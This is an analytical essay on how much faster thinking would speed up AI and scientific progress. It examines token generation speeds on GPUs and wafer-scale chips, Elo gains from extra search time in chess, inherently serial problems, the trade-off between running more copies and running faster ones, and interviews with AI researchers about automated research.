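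Reed argues that AIs get good at what they can practise. Programmers leave behind a written record that is the work itself, so an AI can practise programming. Most other jobs leave only descriptions and advice. Nobody has an archive, for example, of the moves by which negotiators reached their deals. A more efficient learner would need fewer examples, but it would still need some. Reed also doubts that simulated practice would help, because an AI can't judge a simulation of a task it doesn't yet understand. Even in programming, he notes, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a test of software repair. Some information, such as what customers will choose, also doesn't exist until people act.

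Reed gives an example of extra thinking time from his own life. He likes a board game called *Twilight Imperium*, which takes about twelve hours to play. He spends weeks beforehand planning every round, but his plan is useless by about the fifth minute, and he has a losing record. One player's record is weak evidence, but people who have prepared hard for a negotiation will recognise the problem.

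Gwern's diagnosis fits Reed much better than it fits Kelly. A data centre cut off from the economy is very like the chamber, but AI companies sell their models to customers and can learn from how those customers use them. Reed agrees, and concludes that this deployment will set the pace of progress. A more serious objection to his view is that the AI doesn't need to know every job in advance if it can learn a new one as quickly as a capable person does. Reed doubts that researchers could find the best method of learning without real and varied problems to test it on. But programming, mathematics and games already supply a wide range of problems with checkable answers, and a learning method that worked quickly in all of them would probably work fairly quickly elsewhere.

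Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers objections like this, including the claim that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which would take years or decades to collect. It concludes that a lack of data would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating. That seems right, but the slowdown matters a good deal here. An AI in a three-week negotiation has to wait three weeks to learn how it turns out, however fast the AI thinks. A thousand copies in a thousand negotiations would learn much more in that time, so the remedy for Reed's problem is to run more copies rather than to speed up their thinking.

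### More papers than progress

A discovery also has to get from the researcher to everyone else. In *Could AI slow science?*, the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) point out that the number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the available measures, stayed level or slowed. For example, about 90 per cent of the papers behind the 1970 Nobel prizes were less than 20 years old, compared with half in 2015. They admit that every such measure has flaws, but several show the same trend.

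They suspect that the sheer number of papers is part of the cause. Scientists can't read everything, so they fall back on famous work and overlook new ideas. Universities reward people for publishing often, which favours safe projects. AI that helps everyone write more papers would then be like adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the delay.

More recent evidence supports parts of this view. According to *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science*, research by Evans and co-authors found that scientists who use AI publish more and are promoted sooner, but that their work concentrates on a smaller set of questions. *AI in scientific publishing* (2026), in *Science*, reports that checking AI-generated papers is making publishing slower and more expensive. In mathematics, monthly submissions in combinatorics roughly doubled between January and July 2026,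 though *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) warns against treating submissions as a count of discoveries.

Kapoor and Narayanan also worry that AI may predict well without explaining anything. Astronomers once kept the Earth at the centre of the universe by adding small circles to the planets' paths, and their predictions were very accurate. More recently, a neural network trained on ten million planetary orbits became excellent at predicting them without learning the law of gravity. Running the same network a million times faster would have produced the same predictions sooner, with no more understanding. Anissimov's simulations could have the same problem, because a model that has learned the pattern but not the law may fail outside the conditions in which it was tested.

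A reader on the EA Forum objected that the essay discusses AI much like the language models of July 2025, while the people forecasting a century of progress in a decade have a very different future AI in mind. A machine that could do everything a good scientist does, only faster, could read every paper in its field and would not need to publish or get promoted. Most of the obstacles that Kapoor and Narayanan describe come from the way people organise science, and such a machine could do much of its research outside that system. But buyers of any new drug it developed would still want to know that the drug worked, and they would find out at human speed.

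## How fast a capable AI could think

How much thinking time an AI loses to these waits depends on its speed-up factor. The usual figure of a million comes from comparing the speeds of transistors and neurons. Language models, the basis of today's most capable AIs, allow a more direct estimate, because anyone can time how fast they write.

### Fifty tokens a second

A language model writes in tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word. It has to produce them one at a time, because each token depends on all the ones before it. To choose the next token, it passes the text through perhaps a hundred layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's output by large grids of numbers called weights, which the model learned in training.

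A matrix multiplication takes many ticks of a processor's clock. The clock rate, or number of ticks each second, is about 1.4 billion for the A100, a graphics processor (GPU) that Nvidia makes for AI. According to *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, the A100 needs about 30 ticks to reach even its nearest store of data. The smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks, and one large enough to use the chip well takes about 100 microseconds.

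The 2024 post uses this last figure to calculate a speed of thought. A model with 100 layers, each with two multiplications that must run in sequence, needs 200 sequential multiplications per token. At 100 microseconds each, a token takes 20 milliseconds. That is 50 tokens a second, which is not far from human reading speed.

A chip used efficiently produces 50 tokens a second, and a company willing to waste capacity can generate them faster. If each of the 200 multiplications per token took only the minimum 4.5 microseconds, the chip would produce about 1,100 tokens a second, with most of its circuits idle. But multiplications that small can't include all of a large model's weights, so the company would have to divide the model among many chips, which would then have to communicate.

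### Why adding chips stops helping

*Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Epoch, calculates how fast language models can generate tokens. It starts with a single chip, which has to read all the model's weights from memory for every token and then do arithmetic with them. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, has 8 billion weights that take up 16 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100 chip reads 3.3 terabytes a second, so one pass through the weights takes almost 5 milliseconds, which limits the chip to about 200 tokens a second.

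The arithmetic for one token takes only about 16 microseconds, so the chip can do the arithmetic for about 300 separate conversations in the time it takes to read the weights once. On this hardware, 300 copies of a small model can think at nearly the same speed as one, for about the same total cost. Adding copies is therefore cheaper than making a single copy think faster.

Dividing the weights among several chips shortens the reading, because each chip reads only its own share. But the chips have to combine their results about four times in every layer, and this takes longer the more of them there are. In Erdil's simplest version, with N chips,

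time per token = 8 × L × h × (√N − 1) + M/N,

where L is the number of layers, h is the time a message takes between neighbouring chips (about a microsecond), and M is the time one chip would need to read all the weights. As N grows, the second term shrinks and the first one grows. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and runs fastest on 11 chips, at 966 tokens a second. With 100 chips, the same formula gives only about 425. The chipmaker Cerebras (2026) likewise describes a crossover point beyond which more hardware makes a model slower.

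Erdil's full model adds the limited capacity of the network and the fixed delay in starting each operation. It gives these maximum speeds on H100 chips:

| Model | Maximum tokens per second | Number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 215 | 14 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 199 | 125 |
| Llama 3 70B | 189 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 122 | 48 |
| GPT-4 (from a reported design) | 106 | 460 |

These speeds assume an unlimited budget and chips that serve one user at a time. They also rely on speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. This roughly doubles the speed of the larger models. If the large model has an 80 per cent chance of accepting each drafted token, a pass yields at most five tokens on average, however long the draft is.

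Erdil also derives a rule of thumb that the time per token grows roughly with the square root of the number of weights, so a model 100 times larger takes about ten times as long per token. Google's measurements of its PaLM models fit the rule well, with best times of 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds for 8, 62 and 540 billion weights. Larger models have generally been more capable, so gains in capability have tended to reduce speed. New GPUs make up for this only slowly. Erdil estimates that each Nvidia generation raised the speed available at a given price by about 25 per cent, and at that rate a tenfold gain takes about ten generations.

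### Memory beside the processor

The large jumps since then have come mostly from a different kind of chip, which keeps the weights right beside the circuits that use them. The research firm SemiAnalysis writes that GPUs with separate memory cannot match the speeds of these chips. Fortune (2024) reports that a chatbot on chips from the start-up Groq reached 500 tokens a second in February 2024, and that Cerebras passed 2,000 that autumn. Larger models still ran more slowly. The programmer Simon Willison noted that Cerebras's service began in August 2024 at 1,800 tokens a second for a model with 8 billion weights but only 450 for one with 70 billion.

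Cerebras makes each of its chips from a whole silicon wafer, about the size of a dinner plate. One wafer holds 44 gigabytes of data and can read it at 21 petabytes a second, more than 6,000 times as fast as an H100 reads its memory. When a model is too big for one wafer, Cerebras puts different layers on different wafers, and each wafer passes its result to the next.

In May 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights, at 981 tokens a second on about 20 of these machines. VentureBeat (2026) reported the result and said it was 23 times faster than the median provider. The median was therefore about 43 tokens a second, close to the 2024 calculation.

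In August 2026, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* announced that GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's most capable model, ran at up to 750 tokens a second on Cerebras machines. OpenAI says this is up to 14 times the Standard speed, which implies a Standard speed of about 54 tokens a second. Cerebras says it runs the same model at the same precision, so the extra speed doesn't reduce the model's ability. In *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026), written for Cerebras, Joyce Er calculates that GPT-5.6 Sol at this speed was 11 times as fast as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

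GPUs have sped up too. Nvidia's Dion Harris (2026) reports in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* that OpenAI's next flagship runs up to eight times faster than Standard on ordinary Nvidia hardware. OpenAI used its own models to improve the software that made this possible, a small example of AI helping to speed up AI thinking.

Smaller models run much faster. Techzine's *Cerebras launches CS-4 for faster AI inference* reports more than 4,400 tokens a second for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on the CS-4, which Cerebras launched in August 2026. *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) attributes the machine's doubled speed to more power and a higher clock rate. So clock rate does matter when the rest of the chip stays the same. Cerebras also claims that the CS-4 is up to 30 times faster than GPU systems, but The Next Web's *Cerebras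 launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* notes that this figure comes from one model and that Cerebras doesn't name the GPU systems.

A chip from the Canadian start-up Taalas, designed around a single model, is the fastest of all. In February 2026 it ran Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens a second, with each weight rounded to 3 or 6 bits. That model dates from July 2024 and was small even by the standards of the time.

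### From tokens to thought

Turning these speeds into speed-up factors requires an assumed rate for human thought, here 4 tokens a second. That is three words a second, the pace of brisk speech.

| Model and system | Tokens per second | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Standard | about 54 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 190 |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras | 981 | 245 |
| GPT-OSS-120B on Cerebras's CS-4 | 4,400 | 1,100 |
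| Llama 3.1 8B on Taalas's chip | 17,000 | 4,250 |

The factor depends on how fast people are assumed to think. A commenter on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* suggests that a person typing quickly writes about one word a second. If people thought at that speed, Ultrafast would have a factor of about 560.

A bigger problem is that people and AIs may need very different numbers of tokens for the same thought. If a model uses ten times as many tokens as a person needs to do a task, its speed advantage on that task falls from 190 times to 19. People also do much of their thinking without words. A chess player who sees at once that a move is bad uses no tokens, while a language model might write a page about it.

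Diffusion models can write many tokens at once. They start with a whole passage of blanks and fill in some of them at each pass, so ten passes might complete the passage however many tokens it contains. Willison timed one such model at 857 tokens a second, but a diffusion model's speed in tokens is a poor guide to how many steps it can complete in a second when each step depends on the last.

The 2024 post makes a more radical objection. It estimates that the brain does about 10^15 operations a second, while a leading model of the time needed at most 10^12 per token. On these figures, the brain has enough computing capacity to produce at least 1,000 tokens a second, and the post concludes that AI doesn't think faster than people in any meaningful sense. This goes too far, because a rival cares about when the answer arrives, not how much computation it took. But the objection is a fair warning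 about future AIs, since one that matched people at everything might need far more computation per token than today's models and would then think more slowly on the same hardware.

Chess programs show that a machine can match people and still be slower. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue was about as strong as the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it needed a supercomputer. According to one commenter on the post, programs on ordinary computers could match the best people only with far more time to think, so their speed-up factor was well below one.

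The best way to measure an AI's speed advantage over a person would be to time both on the same work. Cerebras has compared the same AI at two speeds, Standard and Ultrafast, on legal, financial and engineering tasks. Ultrafast writes up to 14 times faster than Standard, but it finished the tasks only 5.6 times faster.

### What providers charge for speed

OpenAI's *Flagship models*, its price list from November 2026, lists output from GPT-6 Astra at $50 per million tokens at Standard speed, $100 in Fast mode and $300 in Ultrafast. According to OpenAI's *Fast mode*, that mode runs at up to 2.5 times the Standard speed. Ultrafast costs six times as much as Standard and runs at up to eight times the speed. In February 2026, Anthropic was charging six times the normal price for a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that was only 2.5 times faster.

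Some of the premium may reflect a shortage of machines. James Wang, a marketing director at Cerebras, told VentureBeat that the company's prices per token are usually in the middle or upper range of what GPU providers charge, and that everyone is short of capacity. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra costs $40 per million tokens at Standard speed and $120 at Ultrafast, and the Ultrafast price will double in March 2027.

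Because these prices are per token, they can be used to estimate the cost of a subjective year of continuous thought, which is about 126 million tokens at 4 tokens a second. That much output from GPT-6.2 Astra costs about $5,000 at Standard speed and will cost about $30,000 in Ultrafast from March. (Customers also pay for the text the model reads, which can be a large part of the bill.) Even the higher figure is much less than a researcher's salary, so at speed-up factors in the low hundreds, the price will not stop anyone who badly wants the extra speed from buying it.

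### What a factor of a million would take

A million-fold speedup from 4 tokens a second would mean 4 million tokens a second, or 250 nanoseconds per token. In a model with 100 layers, each layer would have 2.5 nanoseconds to run. Light travels 75 centimetres in that time, and signals in wires and optical fibres travel less far. An A100 GPU completes three or four clock cycles in 2.5 nanoseconds, and its smallest matrix multiplication takes 1,800 times that long.

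On the fastest hardware, reading the weights is no longer the slowest part of producing a token. Kimi K2.6 uses only 32 billion of its weights for each token, which take up 16 gigabytes at 4 bits each. An H100 would need almost 5 milliseconds to read them, but a Cerebras wafer running at its full rate could do it in less than a microsecond. Kimi still took about a millisecond per token on Cerebras's machines, so most of that time must go to other things, such as moving results around and waiting for them.

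On the CS-4, Cerebras has cut the delay between one wafer and the next to 2 microseconds, which is still eight times the allowance for a whole token. If a model fills 20 wafers, the trips between them take about 40 microseconds per token, which would limit it to 25,000 tokens a second even if the computing on each wafer were instantaneous. Speculative decoding might make that limit a few times higher. Without it, the speed-up factor could not exceed about 6,000.

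Cerebras' *Ultrafast Frontier Inference* (2026) sets a target of 5,000 tokens a second for the largest models in 2027 and describes a path to doubling speeds every year for several years. If speeds kept doubling every year, they would reach 4 million tokens a second in about 2037. But while the first few doublings can come from removing avoidable delays, the speed of light would limit the last few.

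### Hardware built for one mind

In the comments on the 2024 post, an engineer who works on AI accelerators argued that a factor of a million is possible with the chip-making methods of the time. Today's chips reuse a few hundred thousand multipliers for different weights. The engineer proposed giving each weight its own multiplier, much as each synapse in the brain does its own work, and estimated that a model with 175 billion weights would then need about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100.

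At 700 watts per H100, this much silicon would draw about 217 megawatts. At the $2 an hour Erdil assumes for renting an H100, it would cost about $620,000 an hour, or $5.4 billion a year. A large company could afford that. OpenAI's agreement with Cerebras, for example, is reportedly worth more than $20 billion.

Distance is a more serious objection. Another commenter pointed out that a machine with 10^15 multipliers would cover about two square kilometres, so light could cross it only about 300,000 times a second. The engineer replied that nobody would build it as a single chip with a single clock, and that thousands of chips connected by light could each handle part of one layer and pass the results on.

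This answers the point about the clock, but moving results across the silicon also takes time. The machine for 175 billion weights would need about 310 square metres of silicon, or about three square metres for each of 100 layers. If one layer were laid out as a flat square, it would be nearly 1.8 metres across, and light would take about 6 nanoseconds to cross it, more than twice the time allowed. Stacking the chips would shorten the distances but make the chips harder to cool.

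The engineer's own figures also give a speedup of less than a million times. In a worked example, a person takes 300 milliseconds to react, and a network of 187 layers does the same task at ten clock ticks per layer. The network would need a 6.25 gigahertz clock to be a million times faster than the person. The H100 runs at about 1.76 gigahertz, so it would be about 280,000 times faster, before accounting for the size of the machine.

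Changing a model's design could speed it up more than a faster clock would. In Erdil's analysis, adding layers slows a model down more than adding width does. At the same number of tokens per second, a wide model with 10 layers could spend ten times as long on each layer as a model with 100. Some designs also run two parts of a layer in parallel, which can halve the number of times the chips must exchange results. But a model with fewer layers performs fewer sequential steps per token, so it may need more tokens to compensate. It is not known how shallow a model could be and still think as well as a person.

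An AI on a chip built for a single model is also hard to upgrade. Willison supposes that Taalas needs a long lead time to put a new model onto its chips, and an AI on such a chip would have to wait just as long for its first upgrade. It could still learn by taking notes, or run a better version of itself on slower, general-purpose chips. But an AI that relied on speed to design its successors would have to give up much of that speed whenever it tested one.

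The engineer doubted that anyone would build such a machine, because companies can earn much more from slower systems that many users share. This is a good reason to think the market won't produce one by itself, but it applies less to a government or an AI that wanted a head start on a rival and didn't need to make a profit.

The factor of 10,000 that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest would be much easier to reach. It needs 40,000 tokens a second, which leaves 250 nanoseconds for each of 100 layers, and light travels 75 metres in that time. That speed is physically possible in a machine the size of a large room, though today's delays between wafers are still too long. It is about 40 times the speed that Artificial Analysis measured for Kimi K2.6.

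## What extra thinking time buys

A machine that thinks 10,000 times faster than a person does 27 years of thinking every day. How much this helps depends on whether the machine keeps making progress for that long or would have given the same answer after an hour. Speed is also less of an advantage if a rival could do the same work with a slightly better mind or a thousand ordinary copies.

### The fast-thinking dog

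Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, turned Vinge's sped-up dog into a general argument. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, was answering people who expect machines to race ahead of us because silicon is faster than brain tissue and keeps getting faster. A dog that thought faster, he replied, would still be unlikely to play chess. Human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training, and Walsh doubted that a higher clock speed could replace them. (He did expect superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years. What he doubted was that their intelligence would then grow explosively.)

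His point about training is weaker than his point about the dog. A mind that needs ten years of practice at proving theorems could get it in about nine hours by running 10,000 times faster, because the practice doesn't involve waiting for physical events. Ten years of practice at surgery would still take roughly ten years, because the operations and the patients' recoveries wouldn't speed up.

Hutter asks whether an agent that acts on its surroundings and learns from the results becomes more intelligent when it runs faster. If the agent and its surroundings speed up equally, their interaction stays the same. If only the surroundings speed up, the agent has more information for each decision but less time to think about it. If only the agent speeds up, it can think longer about each observation but has fewer observations to think about. Hutter expects its decisions to improve in this case,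 but perhaps only up to a limit, because there may be only so much anyone can do with little information.

Extra time helps only if the agent has a way of using it. Many AI programs give better answers the longer they run, but Hutter notes that on realistic learning problems their answers tend to stop improving before they reach the best one. Some problems are also simple enough to solve completely. Anyone can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and after that more thought is useless. A perfect way to play chess exists too, but finding it would take far more calculation than any computer we could build can do, so there is always room for extra time to improve play.

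### More time for the same move

Chess is close to ideal for a fast thinker, because its rules are complete and it requires no experiments. The Elo rating also provides a good measure of playing strength. A player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score about 64 per cent of the points, and one rated 400 points above, about 91 per cent.

The developers of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, have worked out how its rating rises with speed. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of ways to measure the productivity of research, uses their result, which amounts to

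gain in Elo = 143 × ln(speed-up).

Each doubling of speed adds 99 points and each tenfold increase adds 329, however fast the program already is. A million-fold speed-up would therefore add almost 2,000 points, about the difference between a beginner and a world champion, but every 329 points of that gain requires another tenfold increase in thinking.

The gains from further increases in thinking time also seem to shrink. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a program rated 1,658, about the level of a decent club player, when it picks moves without looking ahead. With 100,000 searches per move, which take less than five seconds on a consumer graphics card, its rating is 3,251, well above any human's. But the last tenfold increase in searches added only 137 points.

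The same program allows a direct comparison of time with quality. Its developers also trained a much smaller network to imitate it. With 100,000 searches per move the small network reached 2,873, while the original reached 3,114 with only 10,000. Ten times as much looking ahead did not make up for poorer judgement. The small network was gaining 176 points from a tenfold increase, so it would need more than 200 times as many searches as the original to draw level, and more still if its gains went on shrinking. (Each of its searches is presumably quicker, which would make up some of the difference.)

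*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) reports an experiment that comes closer to Walsh's dog. The experiment cut Stockfish's thinking time to a hundredth at different skill levels. This made a significant difference to how often Stockfish won at the strong levels, but little difference at the weak ones. The comparison with a dog is imperfect, because Stockfish plays badly at the weak levels on purpose, by choosing worse moves than it could find. Still, the result shows that a mind can have a hundred times as long to think and barely improve.

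For many problems, extra time would help little even if it were used perfectly. Suppose the task is to find the best combination of yes-or-no choices, and the only method is to try every combination. Each extra choice doubles the work, so a computer that can handle 40 choices in a day could handle only 60 if it ran a million times faster. Walsh makes the same point about computational complexity in general, but he admits that rules of thumb often give good answers without trying everything. Finding such a rule takes insight. Genewein and colleagues observe that brute-force search with more computing power fails in virtually every serious domain, including chess, and that the breakthroughs came from better ways of deciding where to search.

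### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, are a closer parallel to human thought than chess programs are. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) collects several results on what these models gain from longer reasoning. On four sets of mathematics problems, some from olympiads, one long chain of reasoning consistently did better than a majority vote among several short ones that used the same total number of tokens. On a test of PhD-level science questions, longer reasoning kept raising the score until the model reached its limit on text length, whereas the gains from voting levelled off.

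In these 2025 results, extra thinking time helped more than extra voters, but voting is a poor way to use a group because the voters don't divide the work or see each other's mistakes.

In more recent results, the gains flatten. *cua-speedrun* (2026) measures how quickly AI agents complete tasks on a computer, such as filling in forms and changing settings. At its "high" level of effort, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 75.0 per cent and took 914 seconds. At the next level up, it scored 76.9 per cent and took 1,237 seconds, so 35 per cent more time added less than two points. At lower levels of effort, more thinking could save time. One agent wrote more tokens at medium and high effort than at low, but finished sooner because it needed fewer steps.

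The point at which extra time stops helping can differ a lot between minds. In 2024 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave AI agents and human experts the same AI research problems. With two hours each, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times faster than people, but that wasn't enough to keep them ahead when both had more time.

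Those agents are long out of date, and today's would hold their lead for much longer. METR (2026) has since proposed measuring how much longer with the expenditure horizon, the amount of money at which an agent and a human would improve the solution to a problem equally.

None of this evidence transfers directly to a speed superintelligence. Such a mind thinks as a person does, so it would keep improving for as many subjective hours as a human expert does. The flattening in today's models may be a weakness specific to them, in which case a faster human-level mind would gain more from extra time. It would still face problems that people have failed to solve for centuries, and some of those may need a better idea rather than more hours.

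### Copies instead of speed

Running more copies is usually the easiest way to get more thinking done. But copies duplicate each other's work, wait for each other's results and spend time keeping each other informed. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* calls this the "stepping on toes effect". Economists often describe it with a single number k, between 0 and 1, such that

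N copies do the work of one researcher sped up N^k times.

If k were 1, fifty copies would be as good as one researcher working fifty times faster. With a lower k they are worth less, and the loss grows with the number of copies:

| Copies | Equivalent speed-up if k = 0.4 | If k = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 178 |
| 1,000,000 | 251 | 31,600 |

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses the higher value for research across the whole economy. A commenter on a 2025 essay, *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, calls the lower value about the harshest penalty they have heard of and traces it to studies of software engineering. If 0.4 is right, it takes 100,000 copies to match one researcher who thinks a hundred times faster, so speed is very hard to replace with more copies.

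A value of k as low as 0.4 is plausible for small changes but not for large ones. It implies that increasing a staff from 100 to 1,000 gets the work done 2.5 times faster, which would match many managers' experience. It also implies that 1,000 average researchers achieve no more than one average researcher working at 16 times normal speed, which is hard to believe of any good laboratory. However, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that a growing population of AIs could share out the most divisible tasks first, so k would fall as the population grew. Nobody has run a laboratory with a million researchers, so the figure of 251 extrapolates well beyond any evidence.

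The estimates also come from human organisations, where a field that grows quickly has to hire less able people and pay everyone more. Both make extra researchers look less useful than they are, whereas copies of an AI would all be equally able.

k can determine whether a faster model or more copies would be cheaper. In November 2026 OpenAI was charging six times as much per token for a version of GPT-6 Astra that ran up to eight times faster, so an hour of the fast version could cost up to 48 times as much. At k = 0.4, it would take about 180 normal copies to match the fast version's speed, so the fast version would be much cheaper. At k = 0.75, it would take only 16 copies, and they would cost a third as much as the fast version.

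### Problems that don't divide

Some problems can't be solved faster by adding workers, even when coordination takes no time or effort. Liu and colleagues use the example of Sudoku. Several people could fill in different squares of an easy puzzle at the same time, but in a hard one each number depends on the one before, so only one person can work at a time. A batch of easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but extra people speed up only the easy ones.

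Computer scientists make this precise by modeling a calculation as layers of simple switches. All the switches in a layer work at once, so the number of layers measures how long the calculation takes, and the width of the layers measures how many processors it needs. A problem counts as parallel if the number of layers grows no faster than a fixed power of the logarithm of the input size, and the total number of switches grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size itself. For an input of a million items, that might mean 20 layers, or 20 squared, but not a million. Liu and colleagues call any other problem inherently serial.

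Most experts believe that many of the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time are inherently serial, though nobody has proved this for any of them. The standard example is computing the output of a circuit in which each switch has to wait for the ones that feed it. Another is predicting the paths of many colliding balls. In principle, one can build a computer out of billiard balls, and predicting their paths would then mean running the computer's program. Liu and colleagues think that mathematical reasoning and planning a series of decisions are also examples.

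"The Serial Scaling Hypothesis", a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, argues that progress on some problems requires more steps in sequence, and that adding processors is not enough. One example is neural networks that control a simulated human body. A network with eight layers, which run one after another, did better than a network with four layers that was 16 times as wide. Extra width can make up for missing steps, but the width usually has to grow exponentially.

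This is the best theoretical case for speed, because a faster mind can finish a chain of dependent steps sooner and extra copies can't. But Liu and colleagues point out that the theory covers the hardest cases of a problem, and that most cases in practice may split easily into parts that copies can work on at the same time. A rough answer, which is often good enough, may also take far fewer steps.

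A fast mind also gains less from the theory than it seems to, because scientists leave many of these calculations to ordinary computers, which run no faster for an AI that thinks quickly. The AI's speed helps only with the steps it has to reason through itself.

### SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp

Most of the waiting in AI research is for computers. To test whether an idea improves AIs, a company usually has to train a model with it, which can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Many people therefore expect computing power to limit how much AIs could speed up this research.

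Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* tests that expectation by comparing three imaginary companies. All three have the same total computing, measured in years of work by an H100 chip.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | The median at a leading AI company | The usual mix at a leading AI company | The level of the world's 100 best |
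| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

NormalCorp resembles an AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp represents the same company once AIs do all its research. Its researchers work 50 times faster, so its 50 years of work take one calendar year.

Greenblatt and Lifland start with SlowCorp because most people have a sense of how little a small team could do in a week. They guess that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's progress in at most a tenth of its year. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is about as large, so it should also make progress at least ten times faster. Their best guess is 20 times. Anyone who thinks limited computing power would hold AutomatedCorp to NormalCorp's pace has to explain why SlowCorp, with just as much computing power, wouldn't keep up with NormalCorp.

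Fast thinking accounts for only part of the factor of 50. About a factor of three comes from working day and night, which leaves about 17 for thinking speed, better coordination, and handing easy tasks to weaker models combined. OpenAI's fastest models already write far more than 17 times faster than people talk, but the AIs in this comparison also have to be as good as the best human researchers.

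The comparison also combines speed with numbers and ability. Greenblatt and Lifland's allowance for crowding corresponds to a k of 0.3 when the staff grows from 4,000 to 200,000, so having fifty times as many researchers is equivalent to making the original staff about three times faster. Together with fifty times the speed, that makes 160 times as much effective research, from which they expect about 20 times as much progress. If speed and numbers have diminishing returns at the same rate, speed alone would make progress about ten times faster, and the extra researchers would double that. This calculation leaves out the researchers' greater ability, so the true share of speed is smaller.

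Greenblatt and Lifland discuss several reasons the two steps might differ. A week may be too short for people to get properly started, which would make SlowCorp look worse than it should. A company's progress may depend mostly on its few best researchers, and SlowCorp loses those while AutomatedCorp only gains more like them. Companies may also have found the right balance between staff and chips. A farmer with the right amount of water for the land would lose most of the wheat with a hundredth of it but gain little from a hundred times as much, and a company's staff could work the same way.

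They doubt that the balance matters much, because AI research kept adapting as the computing power it used grew more than ten-million-fold in the 12 years before they wrote. They also imagine aliens who are 50 times slower than us and no better at research than our median researcher. These aliens could argue just as well that faster researchers would make little difference to them, and the aliens would be wrong. This argument is a good reply to a general suspicion that we happen to be near a limit, but not to direct evidence about how much experiments are holding research back.

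The strongest objection comes from a commenter on the essay. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for each researcher, and nobody has developed methods for working that way. It would fail partly because its methods didn't suit its resources, and AutomatedCorp would get no corresponding speedup. A SlowCorp that had always had so many chips and so few people would have automated much more of its work. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but the estimate of ten depends on how much slower, and nobody knows that.

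Other commenters argue that the scarce resource is large experiments rather than computing power in general, because some methods work only on large models. One doubts that researchers could have invented today's reasoning models by experimenting on GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that wasn't capable enough to learn to reason. One reply is that AutomatedCorp could settle for a final model about a thousandth of the size, measured in computing power, and run many experiments close to that size. It would give up the equivalent of about four years of progress in algorithms, but that might be worthwhile if it could then improve much faster.

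### What five researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews about a similar scenario with five people who had worked at leading AI companies. Each employee of their company would get 30 digital copies, no more capable than the original but 30 times faster, and the company would have enough extra chips to run them. Together, the copies would do 900 times as much thinking as the original employees. The interviewers asked how much sooner a large project would finish, and how much sooner the field would make a given number of years' progress.

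| Researcher | One large project | The whole field |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times faster | 3 years' progress in 2, 30 years' in 10 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times faster | 5 years' in 18 months |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times faster, possibly much more | 60 years' in 3 |
| 4 | 10 times faster | 3 years' in under 4 months, 10 years' in 3 or 4 years |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 years' in 1, 10 years' in 1 or 2 |

Forethought sums these up as an overall speed-up of 2 to 20 times. By Amdahl's law, if thinking ran 30 times faster and nothing else changed, an overall speed-up of 2 times would mean that about half of research time now goes to things that faster thinking can't shorten. A speed-up of 20 times would mean that only 2 per cent does. So people doing the same kind of work disagreed widely about how much of it is limited by things other than thinking.

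Most of the researchers named the running time of experiments as the main limit. One said that experiments were already queuing for chips. They disagreed about how much more an AI could learn from each experiment by thinking harder about it beforehand. Two expected better design to make experiments only 10 to 15 per cent faster, and one said that an almost perfect choice "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do". Two others expected better design to make experiments at least twice as fast, and perhaps four or five times as fast. One researcher suggested that a few experiments might be far more valuable than all the rest, so even a modest improvement in choosing them would help a lot.

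The sample is small and biased, as it consists of five people from the interviewers' own professional networks, and the interviews took place in March 2024, before reasoning models were released. But the scenario suits the question unusually well because the copies are no cleverer than the people they replace. The interviewees expected 900 times as much thinking to give a speed-up of at most 20 times.

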